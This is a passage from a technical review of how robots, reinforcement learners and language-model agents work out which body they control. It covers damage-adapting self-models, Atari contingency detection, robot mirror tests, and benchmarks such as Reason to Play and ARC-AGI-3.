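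Later robots learned such models from images. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a robot with 12 joints and a single camera mounted on it. The robot started with no information about its shape, learned to predict its own motion, and could then detect damaged parts and adapt its behaviour. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a robot arm with a bent component. After further training on data collected since the damage, the arm's self-model predicted its deformed shape.

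*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that also tries to identify the type of damage. The robot compares the shape its self-model predicts with the shape it observes, and a sudden increase in the error indicates that something has changed. It then searches for the joint angles that would best explain the observed shape. If some set of angles explains it well, the parts are probably intact but a motor didn't go where the robot sent it. If none does, the shape itself must have changed. The player faces a similar problem at her first surprising step, when she has to work out whether her controls or her body changed.

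A robot can also recover without working out what is wrong. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes an earlier method called Intelligent Trial and Error, in which engineers compute a library of gaits in advance and a damaged robot tests a few of them. The paper's own method also records how each gait holds up over longer use, and the robot doesn't have to return to a starting position between tests. On 108 tasks with a simulated six-legged robot, the new method improved the robot's final gait after amputations, fractures and locked joints.

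*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares updating a self-model with adjusting the policy directly. Updating a self-model takes a lot of data but can cope with very large changes. Adjusting the policy directly can work very well on a well-defined task, but it often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the intact one.

### Recovering with fixed weights

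A neural network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, engineers often freeze them, so the network always gives the same action probabilities for the same input. If the input is only the current picture of four identical squares, the network can't respond to a body switch, because the picture looks the same whichever square it controls. To respond, it needs a memory of its recent actions and the movements that followed.

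A network with memory still has to learn how to use it during training. If the controlled square never changed during a training game, the network could score perfectly by finding its square at the start and sticking to it. It would then be as slow to adjust after a switch as the observer that assumes switches never happen. If training games included switches, training would reward the network for continuing to check which square it controlled. It could then adjust to a switch by updating its memory while its weights stayed fixed.

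In *DMAP*, Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis changed the length and thickness of body parts in four simulated walkers and runners. The policy could sense its joint angles and speeds but not its proportions, so the same reading could come from different bodies. In most cases, a network that received the last 30 steps of movement and action, about half a second, could infer enough about the body to do nearly as well as one given the exact proportions. With the largest changes to a one-legged hopper, however, it scored 730, while the network given the proportions scored 919.

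Chiappa and colleagues also designed a policy that learned to use this history without being taught to imitate the better-informed network. When they removed what it had inferred about its body, its score with medium-sized changes fell from 1,316 to 748 for the hopper and from 893 to 470 for a two-legged walker. The score for a four-legged body fell only 5 percent, probably because that body doesn't fall over as easily. An agent evidently needs little information about its body when the task tolerates errors. Chiappa and colleagues mention a similar case in desert ants, which can walk immediately after their legs are artificially lengthened or shortened but misjudge how far they have gone.

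In these tests each body stayed the same for a whole episode. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, also studied changes that happen while a robot is walking. They first trained a policy in simulation on many versions of a four-legged robot, giving it the true joint limits and weight each time, and then froze it. A second network learned to estimate these values from the last 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. After a sudden change, its estimates became accurate within about 0.4 seconds, the time it takes for all data from the old body to leave this window. A 50-step window generally gave more accurate estimates but would have kept the outdated data for longer. Choosing the window length involves the same compromise as choosing the number of mismatches in the grid game.

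They then tested a real robot ten times under each of four conditions, with the change in place from the start. The table gives the number of successful trials.

| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 3 | 7 |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0 | 5 |

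Adaptation helped in every condition, but the robot still failed seven times in ten when its leg could barely move. A policy may be unable to do anything useful with a correct estimate. For changes mid-walk, Li and colleagues show individual examples, in which the robot used its restricted leg as a crutch.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, left out the separate estimate. They trained one network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels and gave it a memory of up to 18 seconds. The network never receives a description of the robot's body. They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots not seen in training, and scored how far each robot moved towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

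| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Short memory, but given information about the body's structure | 0.78 |
| Different memory design, same training | 0.37 |
| Policy trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |

The policy that scored 0.37 also had a memory and trained on the same variety of robots, so the design of the memory matters a great deal. The short-memory policy's result is harder to interpret because that policy differed from LocoFormer in two ways.

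On real robots, the network coped with damage that was not included in its training. When the experimenters locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards at first but could walk on the other three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began to take large swings from the thigh. A robot on wheels started walking when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they were released. In the hardest case, a two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked stably on its third, because the network's memory carried over between attempts. These are demonstrations rather than measured success rates, but the robots adapted far faster than earlier robots, which needed hours to relearn walking. However, training the network took 500 times as much computation as training a policy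 for a single robot.

A network's weights can also change while it runs, without further training by reward. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) tests networks that learn rules for adjusting their own connections as the body moves. Training used a simulated four-legged body, either intact or with one of its front legs shortened, and the later test used bodies with a shortened rear leg. A standard reinforcement learning policy did significantly better on the training bodies, but the self-adjusting networks scored higher on the new ones.

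## Learning methods built to find the controlled body

Unlike the damaged robots, an agent that sees several bodies has to work out which one it controls, and some designers give it a separate component for this. Most of these components learn to guess the agent's action from a change in the picture, to predict the picture from the action, or to measure how much an action alters what happens next.

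### Guessing the action from two pictures

A bystander who sees two successive pictures of the grid and knows which square the player controls can tell from that square's move which key she pressed in between. A network trained to guess the key over thousands of such pairs can therefore improve by attending to the controlled square and ignoring the others.

*Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* describes an older method, which looks for the pixels of the next picture that would change if the agent pressed a different key. The researchers could identify these pixels exactly with an Atari emulator, by saving a game, trying one key, returning to the saved moment and trying another. They used the results to train a predictor. For each small block of the screen, it receives the surrounding colours in the current and previous pictures, and returns the probability that the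 agent controls the block. A second program turns these probabilities into one estimate of the avatar's position, assuming that the avatar moves smoothly. The learning agent then receives this estimate along with its usual description of the screen.

The researchers tested two such descriptions on 46 games that they had not used to design the method. Adding the position to the first description significantly improved the score in 17 games and lowered it in 7, while adding it to the second improved the score in 22 and lowered it in 6. In Asterix, one of the games used for design, the agent's actions also affect the icons that show its remaining lives, so the position was only roughly right until the agent was on its last life. The position rarely helped in games with a scrolling screen, because the player controls too much of the picture.

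Most environments can't return to a saved moment, so the researchers also tried learning from ordinary play. They trained a model to predict which pixels change colour after each action, and counted a pixel as controlled if the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. Space Invaders worked best with a threshold of 0.1, but Beam Rider needed 10. They used 4 for all games, which made the tracker unreliable in many of them.

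Deep Q-Networks are neural networks that learn to play Atari games using their own learned description of the screen. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) reports that they achieved much better results than earlier approaches. Because these networks learn their own description, a designer has less need to add the avatar's position.

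Choi and colleagues also estimated the avatar's position, but used it for exploration. Their network divides the screen into a 9 by 9 grid. For each cell, it scores every possible action based on what the cell contains and how it has changed since the previous picture. It also gives each cell a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of the scores determines the network's guess at which action the agent took, and training makes the correct action more probable. The weight should therefore collect on cells that reveal the action. The cell with the most weight serves as the estimate of the avatar's position, without anyone having to label the avatar.

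Choi and colleagues checked this estimate in four games and found it was typically one or two cells off. They used it to reward the agent for reaching places it had rarely visited. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, a standard learner scored 29 without this reward and 11,618 with it. Other researchers got 1,797 from the standard learner, but the gain is still large against that score. With a different learner, replacing the estimates with the true values from the game's memory made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge, but it raised the score in Private Eye from 5,316 to 24,296.

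Training a network to guess the agent's action doesn't always teach it where to look. Choi and colleagues point out that keys have no effect mid-jump, so the picture doesn't show which one the agent pressed. They also warn about agents that strongly prefer certain actions. If an agent presses "right" 97 percent of the time, a network can reach 97 percent accuracy by always guessing "right".

Neither Atari method should be able to pick the player's square from four identical ones. In Choi and colleagues' network, a cell's weight depends only on what the cell contains in the current picture, so four identical squares get about the same weight, whichever one the player controls. The 2012 predictor takes colours as input, but not actions. Both methods learn what the avatar looks like and use that to find it, which is enough to find the chicken in Freeway.

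A network can score well above chance at guessing actions without having found the controlled body. If it counts how many of the four squares moved in each direction and answers with the most common direction, it will name the right key 53 percent of the time when the decoys move at random, compared with 25 percent by chance.

A fairly small change might solve the problem. The agent knows which key it pressed, so it could guess the key separately from each square's movement, compare each guess with the real key and keep a running tally. This is roughly what the ideal observer does.

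### Predicting the agent's own movement

In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) reverse the task. Their network takes three successive camera images and the robot's next actions, and predicts the camera image up to ten steps later.

The network first compresses the pictures into a list of 2,048 numbers and reserves 32 of them for the robot. It updates only these 32, one action at a time, and then draws the future picture from all 2,048. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between the drawn pixels and the real ones. Since 32 numbers can't describe the whole changing scene, the network does best by using them for whatever it can most easily predict from the actions, which is mainly the robot's own body.

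Nunes and colleagues trained this network together with DrQ-v2, an existing reinforcement learner that works from camera images. They found that a robot pursuing its task from the start made too few kinds of movement for the network to learn from, so they began with 25,000 steps of random movement. Adding the network improved DrQ-v2's learning in 17 of 25 simulated tasks, which involved handling objects or moving around. The combined system also did better in most tasks than SEAR, a similar method that receives the robot's outline from the simulator.

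The gains were larger in tasks that require a tool. Once the robot arm has picked up a hammer, the network can predict the hammer's movement from the robot's actions, so the hammer becomes part of what the 32 numbers describe. SEAR's supplied outline can't adapt in this way. The addition gave no benefit in tasks with distracting, changing backgrounds. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the network wasted capacity on drawing the background, or that settings they had tuned on other tasks didn't suit these.

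This network would also have trouble with the four squares, because its input contains the recent pictures but not the key presses that led to them. If the controlled square varies between games and the next key is "up", the network can't determine which square the key will move. Based on the input alone, each square has a 44 percent chance of moving up and a 19 percent chance of moving in each of the other directions. The drawing with the smallest squared error would therefore show every square smeared across the four cells around it. Adding the past key presses to the input would provide the evidence needed to identify the controlled square.

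### Robots with mirrors and twins

A robot can also use its prediction errors to decide whether a body in view is its own. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) placed a TIAGo robot in front of a mirror. The robot moved its hand left and right with random pauses, and after about ten seconds it had learned to predict from its joint angles where the hand would appear in the camera picture. It then raised its estimate of the probability that it was looking at itself when its predictions were accurate, and lowered the estimate when they were wrong. The robot recognised itself in all 100 runs, ten at each of ten positions in front of the mirror.

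The researchers then replaced the mirror with a similar robot that made the same movements but with its own random pauses. TIAGo could not learn to predict this robot's hand and correctly classified it as not its own. It also classified a person who tried to imitate its movements as not itself, because small differences in timing produced surprises.

TIAGo's arm sometimes followed the other robot's or the person's hand. Its program reduces prediction errors partly by moving the arm, and moving the arm towards whichever hand it sees can reduce the error. This tendency could cause problems with decoys on the screen, because following a decoy makes it harder to rule out.

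*MirrorBench* (2026) criticises robot mirror tests for simplifying the problem or giving the robot strong prior knowledge. Both criticisms apply to TIAGo. Its program can handle only one moving object at a time, so the robot never had to choose between candidates. It also had a classifier, trained before it saw the mirror, that could recognise the kind of visual motion its hand produces. But some prior knowledge is useful in practice. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which studies how reflections affect general-purpose robot policies, mentions earlier work in which a robot used what it had learned about its own movements to infer a mirror's viewpoint.

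*BrainCog* (2022) describes a test in which three identical robots move their arms at random in front of a mirror at the same time. Each robot has learned how the angle of its arm relates to the angle it sees, and it chooses the reflection that best fits its prediction. The test is close to one using copies with separate randomness, but it is easier because robots that move at random diverge much sooner than robots with the same strong habits.

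Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, match postures instead of predicting movement. Their system receives a humanoid robot's 29 joint angles, the direction the robot is facing, and two silhouettes from a camera picture, one of which is the robot's own. The system converts the joint readings and each silhouette into short lists of numbers, then chooses the silhouette whose list is more similar to the list for the joints.

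Nobody tells the system which silhouette is correct, even during training. It learns by using the fact that the robot's present posture must fit one of the silhouettes in the present picture but will rarely fit any in a picture from another moment. After training, it chose correctly 99.69 percent of the time when the other silhouette was a person's and 99.50 percent when it was an identical simulated robot's. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, chose correctly only 62 percent of the time in the second test.

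The identical robot was close to a replay decoy, because Chen and colleagues took its postures from a separate pool of simulated data and paired them at random with the first robot's. But a random posture seldom resembles the current one, so a recording chosen to match the robot's current activity would be harder to reject. The system also does not use the robot's motor commands, so it should recognise the robot's body just as well if someone else were moving its limbs. This makes its ability closer to a sense of ownership than of agency.

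Chen and colleagues then used the chosen silhouettes to train a three-dimensional model of the robot, which predicts the space its body fills in any posture. To test how much identity mistakes matter, they swapped some of the silhouettes. When every silhouette was correct, the overlap between the predicted and true shapes scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.87 with a tenth of the silhouettes swapped and to 0.11 with half swapped. With mild errors, the model kept the robot's main shape but added a faint body where the other robot stood.

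The system's own choices gave the same score as perfect labels. The real robot used a model of its hand to plan how to reach a small lamp, and it got close enough to switch the lamp on in 44 of 50 attempts. The robot therefore had a self-model in the modest sense.

### Measuring an action's influence

Xu and Triesch reward an agent for actions that change what is likely to happen. Their Causal Action Influence Score compares the outcomes after a given action with outcomes overall, using a measure called the *1-Wasserstein distance*. If each set of outcomes is a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. For outcomes that lie along a line, it is

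W = ∫₀¹ |*q*ₐ(τ) − *q*(τ)| dτ

where *q*(τ) is the value that a fraction τ of all outcomes fall below, and *q*ₐ(τ) is the same for outcomes after action *a*.

Suppose an infant kicks half the time. After a kick, a toy hanging above the crib moves 3 or 5 centimetres to the right, with equal probability. Without a kick, it moves 0 or 2 centimetres, also with equal probability. Overall, the toy is equally likely to move 0, 2, 3 or 5 centimetres. Lining up the movements after a kick (3, 3, 5, 5) with the overall movements (0, 2, 3, 5) gives differences of 3, 1, 2 and 0. The score for kicking is the average of these differences, 1.5 centimetres.

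Suppose a draught adds a random displacement to every movement, whether or not the infant kicks. It becomes much harder to tell what caused any one movement, but the true score is still 1.5, because the draught spreads out both sets of outcomes equally and kicks still move the toy 1.5 centimetres further than average. The agent only needs more observations to estimate the score. This relies on kicks pushing the toy in a consistent direction, because the draught would lower the score if they sent it left or right at random.

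Xu and Triesch tested the score on a simulated infant lying under a toy mobile. Every 0.6 seconds, the infant chooses which of 12 joints to move. The mobile hangs free for the first 500 steps. An invisible rope ties it to one wrist or ankle for the next 1,500 steps, and the rope is gone for the last 500. The infant has to find out which limb moves the mobile. This reverses the grid game, because the object is known and there are several possible causes.

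Xu and Triesch compared the influence score with two simpler rewards, one for the distance the mobile travelled and one for the amount of change in the infant's view. In calm conditions, the infant learned to move the attached limb with all three. They then applied a random force of 40 newtons to the mobile throughout the simulation. The two simpler rewards became high and erratic in every phase, and the infant failed to learn from them because it no longer caused most of the movement, even though the first reward measured the distance perfectly. The influence score still identified the attached limb.

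The force had no effect on the infant's choices, so it was noise and not a common cause like the flashing light, although Xu and Triesch present the result as a success for causal inference over correlation. The score compares outcomes under the infant's usual behaviour, so a common cause could still distort it.

They also tried to reproduce an *extinction burst*, a temporary increase in effort when an action stops working. They added a reward for surprise, the difference between what the infant predicted and what happened. When the rope disappeared, surprise rose sharply and the infant briefly tried harder to move the limb. Combining surprise with either of the simpler rewards did not produce a clear burst.

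The burst is weak evidence that the simulation resembles a real infant, because any agent rewarded for surprise will repeat an action whose results have become surprising. Real infants also don't consistently show a burst. Spisak, Benad and colleagues note in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants* that some studies found one, but that Rochat and Striano did not report one in infants sucking on a pacifier that made sounds. In Spisak and colleagues' simulations of that study, a larger memory for past sounds was a key factor in whether the infant adapted its sucking to the sounds.

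Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, measure an agent's influence on many objects at once. The agent may control several drones, robot dogs or lights among others that it doesn't control. It sends its control signals in random order, with pauses in between. For each object and signal, the program calculates how much more the object changed after the signal than after a pause. It then repeatedly shuffles the record of when the agent sent the signal to see how often a difference of that size arises by chance. If this is rare enough, the object counts as part of the agent's body. The program also returns the average effect of each signal, so the agent learns its control mapping.

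With a threshold of 5 percent, the method found 99.7 percent of the agent's drones, but nearly half of the drones it selected were not the agent's. So many comparisons give decoys many chances to pass by luck. With a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of comparisons, the method still found 97 percent of the agent's drones, and 99 percent of its selections were correct. When dogs, drones and lights were mixed together, it found only 56 percent of the agent's objects, and 59 percent of its selections were correct. Stronger interference from other agents caused no obvious drop in performance.

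### Recordings, copies, delay and new controls

Researchers have tried few of these methods on the hardest variants. In the table, "tested" marks experimental results, and the other entries are inferences from how each method works. The copies always move in step with the agent.

| Method | Recording | Copy | Delay | Changed controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Fails if it looks like the avatar | Fails if it looks like the avatar | Tested: copes when a quarter of actions repeat the previous one. Longer delays: fails | Still finds the avatar by its appearance |
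| Nunes and colleagues | Fails if it looks like the avatar | Treats it as part of the body | Early predictions fail | Predicts wrongly until retrained |
| Lanillos and colleagues | Tested: rejects a twin that is out of step | Accepts it as itself | Likely to reject its own late image | Tested: learns each new mirror position |
| Chen and colleagues | Tested: rejects random recorded postures | Cannot tell them apart | Less accurate during fast movement | Unaffected if the joint sensors still work |
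| Xu and Triesch | Low score if actions are random | Same score as the real body | Score disappears beyond one step | Relearns gradually |
| Sun and colleagues | Tested: copes with other agents' objects. Recording: rejects it | Counts it as part of the body | Finds no body | Can miss the body |

In a test with mirrors, Sun and colleagues' method detected reflections as well as the original objects, which supports their entry for copies. They counted the reflections as correct, so the test didn't require the agent to tell its body from its reflection.

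The influence score can also be wrong for copies with separate randomness if the goal's position leads the agent and the copy to make the same moves. The goal is then a common cause, like the flashing light, and the same remedies work.

Delay is a problem because most of these methods compare an action with what happens immediately afterwards. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that an action has no effect on later steps, so their program would miss a drone that responded late. It could test each possible delay, but this would require more comparisons and therefore a stricter threshold. With a delay of five steps, the first five movements that *Ego-Foresight* has to predict depend on actions missing from its input.

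Sun and colleagues also assume that each signal keeps the same meaning. If someone swapped "left" and "right" halfway through a test, a drone would go left after half of the "left" signals and right after the other half. The average effect would be zero, so the program would probably classify the drone as outside the agent's control. Analysing recent steps separately could prevent this error. The swap wouldn't affect Chen and colleagues' robot, because its joint sensors measure where its limbs are, whichever command moved them. A longer arm would be harder for the robot to handle, because the same joint angles would then produce an unfamiliar silhouette.

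## How general-purpose agents perform

General-purpose agents have no component designed to find the body they control, so they must find it through learning or reasoning. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues compared such agents with 124 people on simple games in which players had to work out which of several candidates they controlled. People performed nearly optimally, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a neural network by reward, were far from optimal.

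De Freitas and colleagues treat a minimal self as a body that the agent represents, places in space and time, and recognises as itself. To meet this definition on the grid, the player would have to represent one of the four squares, know where it is now, and recognise it as the one she controls. A policy that pushes its square into a corner and counts steps from there can reach the goal without doing any of this.

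### Why trial and error is slow

A deep reinforcement learner stores most of what it learns in its weights, and each round of training changes them only slightly. The changes are deliberately small because the same weights serve every situation, and a large change that suited one game could ruin the agent's play in others. Small changes work well for facts that stay the same, such as what happens at a wall, but badly for "I control square 3", which is true in one game and usually false in the next. Training pushes the weights a little towards square 3, then a little towards square 1, and the pushes roughly cancel out.

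The agent therefore has to keep the answer in its memory, like the robots that adapted to damage with fixed weights. Many well-known algorithms have very little memory. A standard Deep Q-Network receives only the last few frames, not the keys it pressed, so it can't check which square they controlled.

An agent with a suitable memory may still not learn to use it if there is an easier way to score. Suppose the player's square is the leftmost one in nine training games out of ten. An agent can do well in those nine games by always steering the leftmost square, which requires only the current picture. To find its square by testing, it has to remember which key it pressed, compare the key with each square's movement, and steer the square that matched. None of these skills improves the score without the other two, so early training does little to develop them. Once the agent relies on the leftmost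 square, testing would improve its score in only one game in ten. If the experimenter then arranges the four squares at random, the agent will try to steer the right one in only a quarter of the games.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for fixed cues of this kind in agents that play Atari games. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height roughly matches the ball's. Earlier work had found that agents learn to watch the opponent's paddle for this reason. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced an agent's choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be attending to everything relevant. However, the agent did worse when the researchers hid the opponent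 or changed how it moved.

To find out how common such shortcuts are, Blüml and colleagues built more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball is flying towards the agent. In one version of Freeway, the cars don't move, so the chicken can walk straight across. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames each, or more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed. On a set of about 30 variations of 17 games, the average performance of every type of agent dropped.

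The researchers also tested more than 120 people, each on one of 15 games. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 games but fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA, the deep learner that coped best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

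The comparison favours people in two ways. Blüml and colleagues chose games in which most agents did worse and in which the researchers expected people to do at least as well. People, unlike the agents, could also keep learning while they played the altered version. Still, an agent that has learned to cross a road shouldn't need more training when the cars stop.

Some agents received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did. So an agent can be given the objects directly and still rely on the wrong ones.

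None of these variations changed which object the agent controlled, so the study did not measure how well agents find their avatar. It does support the general explanation that reward often teaches an agent a cue that happens to work.

### Finding the avatar by reasoning

A *large reasoning model* is a language model that has learned to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. It can work out which object it controls within a single game, without any change to its weights. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models on games that 32 people had played in a brain scanner. Each person played six nine-level games. The games involved collecting keys, pushing boxes, chasing birds or guiding other characters, and players had to discover the rules themselves.

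People saw coloured squares. The models received the same information as a text list giving each object's name, such as GREEN or ORANGE, and its position on the grid. The list did not indicate which object was the avatar.

Botos and colleagues print excerpts from DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning in a game called Zelda, where the player has to collect a key and take it to a door. In this run, the instructions gave only the available actions and the reply format. The model's first chain of reasoning was 12,115 characters long, and most of it was about which object, if any, the model controlled. It considered whether the agent might be GREEN or DARKBLUE and worked out which moves would be possible in each case. It then chose "up". When DARKBLUE moved from row 9 to row 8, the model concluded that this was its character. It immediately compared the distances to GREEN and ORANGE and planned to go to the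 nearer one first.

One press is less conclusive than the model assumed. An object moving at random in four directions would also have gone up a quarter of the time. If the model had started with even odds between controlling DARKBLUE and DARKBLUE moving at random, it should have been 80 percent sure of its control after this press. But a mistake would have wasted only a few moves, and each later press tested the conclusion again.

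This was an easy self-identification problem because the objects had different colours. Once the model knew that DARKBLUE was its character, it could recognise the character by name. If four objects had all been called GREY, it would have had to follow each one from step to step. The example is also a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration, and they did not count how often the models identified their characters correctly.

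They did count how many steps each player needed to win a level for the first time, including the steps spent finding the avatar and learning the rules. The table compares people and two of the reasoning models with three other agents. DDQN is a variant of the Deep Q-Network. EfficientZero learns to predict the results of its actions and plans ahead. EMPA starts with a list of the kinds of rules such games can have and calculates which fit what it sees, somewhat like an ideal observer for whole games.

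| Player | Median steps to first win, Zelda | Average of the medians across games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49 | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 54 | 65 |
| EMPA | 197 | 312 |
| EfficientZero | 386 | 173 |
| DDQN | 23,940 | 4,657 |

The figures include only levels that the player eventually won. EfficientZero's figures apparently leave out its practice on easier levels. When Botos and colleagues counted this practice, EfficientZero's learning times were about as far from people's as DDQN's were.

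DeepSeek V3.2 won 65 percent of all the levels, more than any other reasoning model, and people won 75 percent. People had an advantage because they moved on to the next level after a minute even if they hadn't won. A model had to win twice in a row to move on, so it never reached the levels after one it couldn't solve.

The models did much worse when they had to act without reasoning, even though they still received all their past observations and actions, which were the evidence they needed to find their avatar. DeepSeek V3.2 won only 18 percent of the levels, and the largest Qwen model fell from 55 percent to 19. This condition removed both the reasoning from earlier steps and the chance to reason about the current one, so the results don't show which mattered more.

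This may also explain why earlier language models did poorly. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports that deep reinforcement learners and plain language models failed to solve games in this family efficiently, while people learned most of them quickly. Botos and colleagues note that this earlier work used a model that predates reasoning models and compressed the whole interaction into a separate prompt for each step.

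The models' prior knowledge is harder to assess. Their training data includes a lot of text about video games, and several of these games resemble famous ones. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for this. If a model has learned in training that most games have a player character, it will look for one. That expectation is sensible, but the model didn't learn it from the game being tested.

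The games also never change their rules partway through, so a model that has found its avatar doesn't need to check again. The larger study included brain scans, but in that part the models only received recordings of people playing, so they had no avatar of their own to find. A harder version would be fairly easy to build because the project's online editor lets visitors add a second avatar to a level.

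### Mirrors and other robots

In Ziliotto and colleagues' mirror test, the models have to identify themselves from pictures. Each has up to 100 steps to walk to the one of three cubes that matches its robot's colour. Eight models each completed 21 runs in each of five conditions:

- **Mirror:** the robot is alone in a room with a mirror.
- **No mirror:** the room is the same, but nothing in it shows the robot's colour.
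- **False statement:** there is a mirror, but the instructions begin by telling the model that it is a robot of the wrong colour.
- **Other robots:** one to six other robots move around the room, and the model can see them directly as well as in the mirror.
- **Clutter:** other robots and objects partly hide the reflection, and the model names a colour instead of choosing a cube.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Guessing among three cubes would give 33 percent in the first four conditions.

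| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

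With 21 runs, most of these figures have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The condition with other robots is the closest to a test with several bodies. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube in 15 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each did so in 14. A model that guessed in every run would get 14 or more right about 0.2 percent of the time. GPT 5.1 got eight right, and a guessing model would do at least that well 40 percent of the time.

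Ministral was not guessing, although its score of 33 percent also looks like chance. It chose a cube in only eight of its 21 runs and was right in seven of those eight, but runs without a choice counted as failures. It seems to have been able to find its colour but usually ran out of steps before choosing a cube.

Claude did worse with other robots in the room than without them, as one would expect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and scored 71 percent instead of 43. This could be luck, but the other robots may have made it more careful, since it took 43 steps on average to decide instead of 24, and the mirror came into view in 95 percent of its runs instead of 76.

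A successful run doesn't prove that the model compared its own movements with those in the mirror. The robot can't see its own body directly, so any robot in plain view must be another one, and the model can ignore any reflection that matches it. If the other robots' colours came from the study's full list of ten, many would have matched no cube, so the model could have ruled those out too. Ziliotto and colleagues pool the results from runs with one other robot and runs with six, so their results don't show whether success fell with more robots.

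Comparing movements was also difficult because, at each step, the model received only one picture, its position and direction, and a written history of the previous step. To tell whether a reflection had turned with it, the model had to compare the new picture with its own description of the previous one. If that description left out the reflection's posture, the model couldn't make the comparison. The player on the grid would have the same trouble if she saw only one picture at a time and had to rely on notes.

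Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded how each model reached its decision. They measured how many steps it took, whether the mirror came into view before it decided, whether it had seen the mirror first in the runs where it succeeded, and whether it ever named the right colour. They also counted the runs in which it named a colour before seeing the mirror, which they call confabulation.

These measures show that failing to get the mirror into view was rarely the main problem. With other robots in the room, Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view before deciding in 95 percent of its runs but succeeded in only 19 percent. In the basic mirror condition, Claude was the best model, yet it named a colour before seeing the mirror in 62 percent of its runs. Most of these 13 early answers were right, although Claude had not yet seen any evidence for them. Three were wrong in runs where the mirror later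 came into view, and Claude corrected all three.

Claude also chose correctly in 52 percent of the runs without a mirror, where it could only guess. One model would do this well by chance about 6 percent of the time, so such a result isn't very surprising among eight models. The false statement had a much stronger effect, reducing Claude's success from 90 percent to 14 percent. The mirror was in view in all these runs, so Claude probably followed the instructions over the reflection. Models learn to treat such instructions as authoritative, so this condition measures instruction-following as well as vision.

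The low scores in the cluttered room are hard to interpret. The instructions for this condition were to explore the room, observe the other robots and fill in a field called "identification". They did not include finding out the model's own colour. Many models finished without deciding which colour they were, which may have been reasonable given those instructions.

### Games without instructions

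Newer models have played ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. The basic prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 games, 110 of which the designers keep private so that models can't train on them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed it on their first attempt. To score a level, the designers divide a human baseline by the number of actions the player took and square the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

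In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The designers' tests had shown that models could process the images well enough to solve some games when researchers gave them a suitable strategy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded games to examine how the next two models failed. The most common problem was that a model identified an action's effect but didn't turn it into a usable rule. For instance, it might identify that a key rotated an object without working out that it should rotate the object to match a target. The models also often mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout.

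One game, ka59, involves a problem close to self-identification. It has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can click to switch between the characters. Opus 4.7 mistook this switch for a teleport of the character it was controlling. The mistake is understandable because the two can look alike when the characters are similar. In both cases, the keys stop moving something in one place and start moving something in another. To tell the difference, the model had to check whether the old character was still there.

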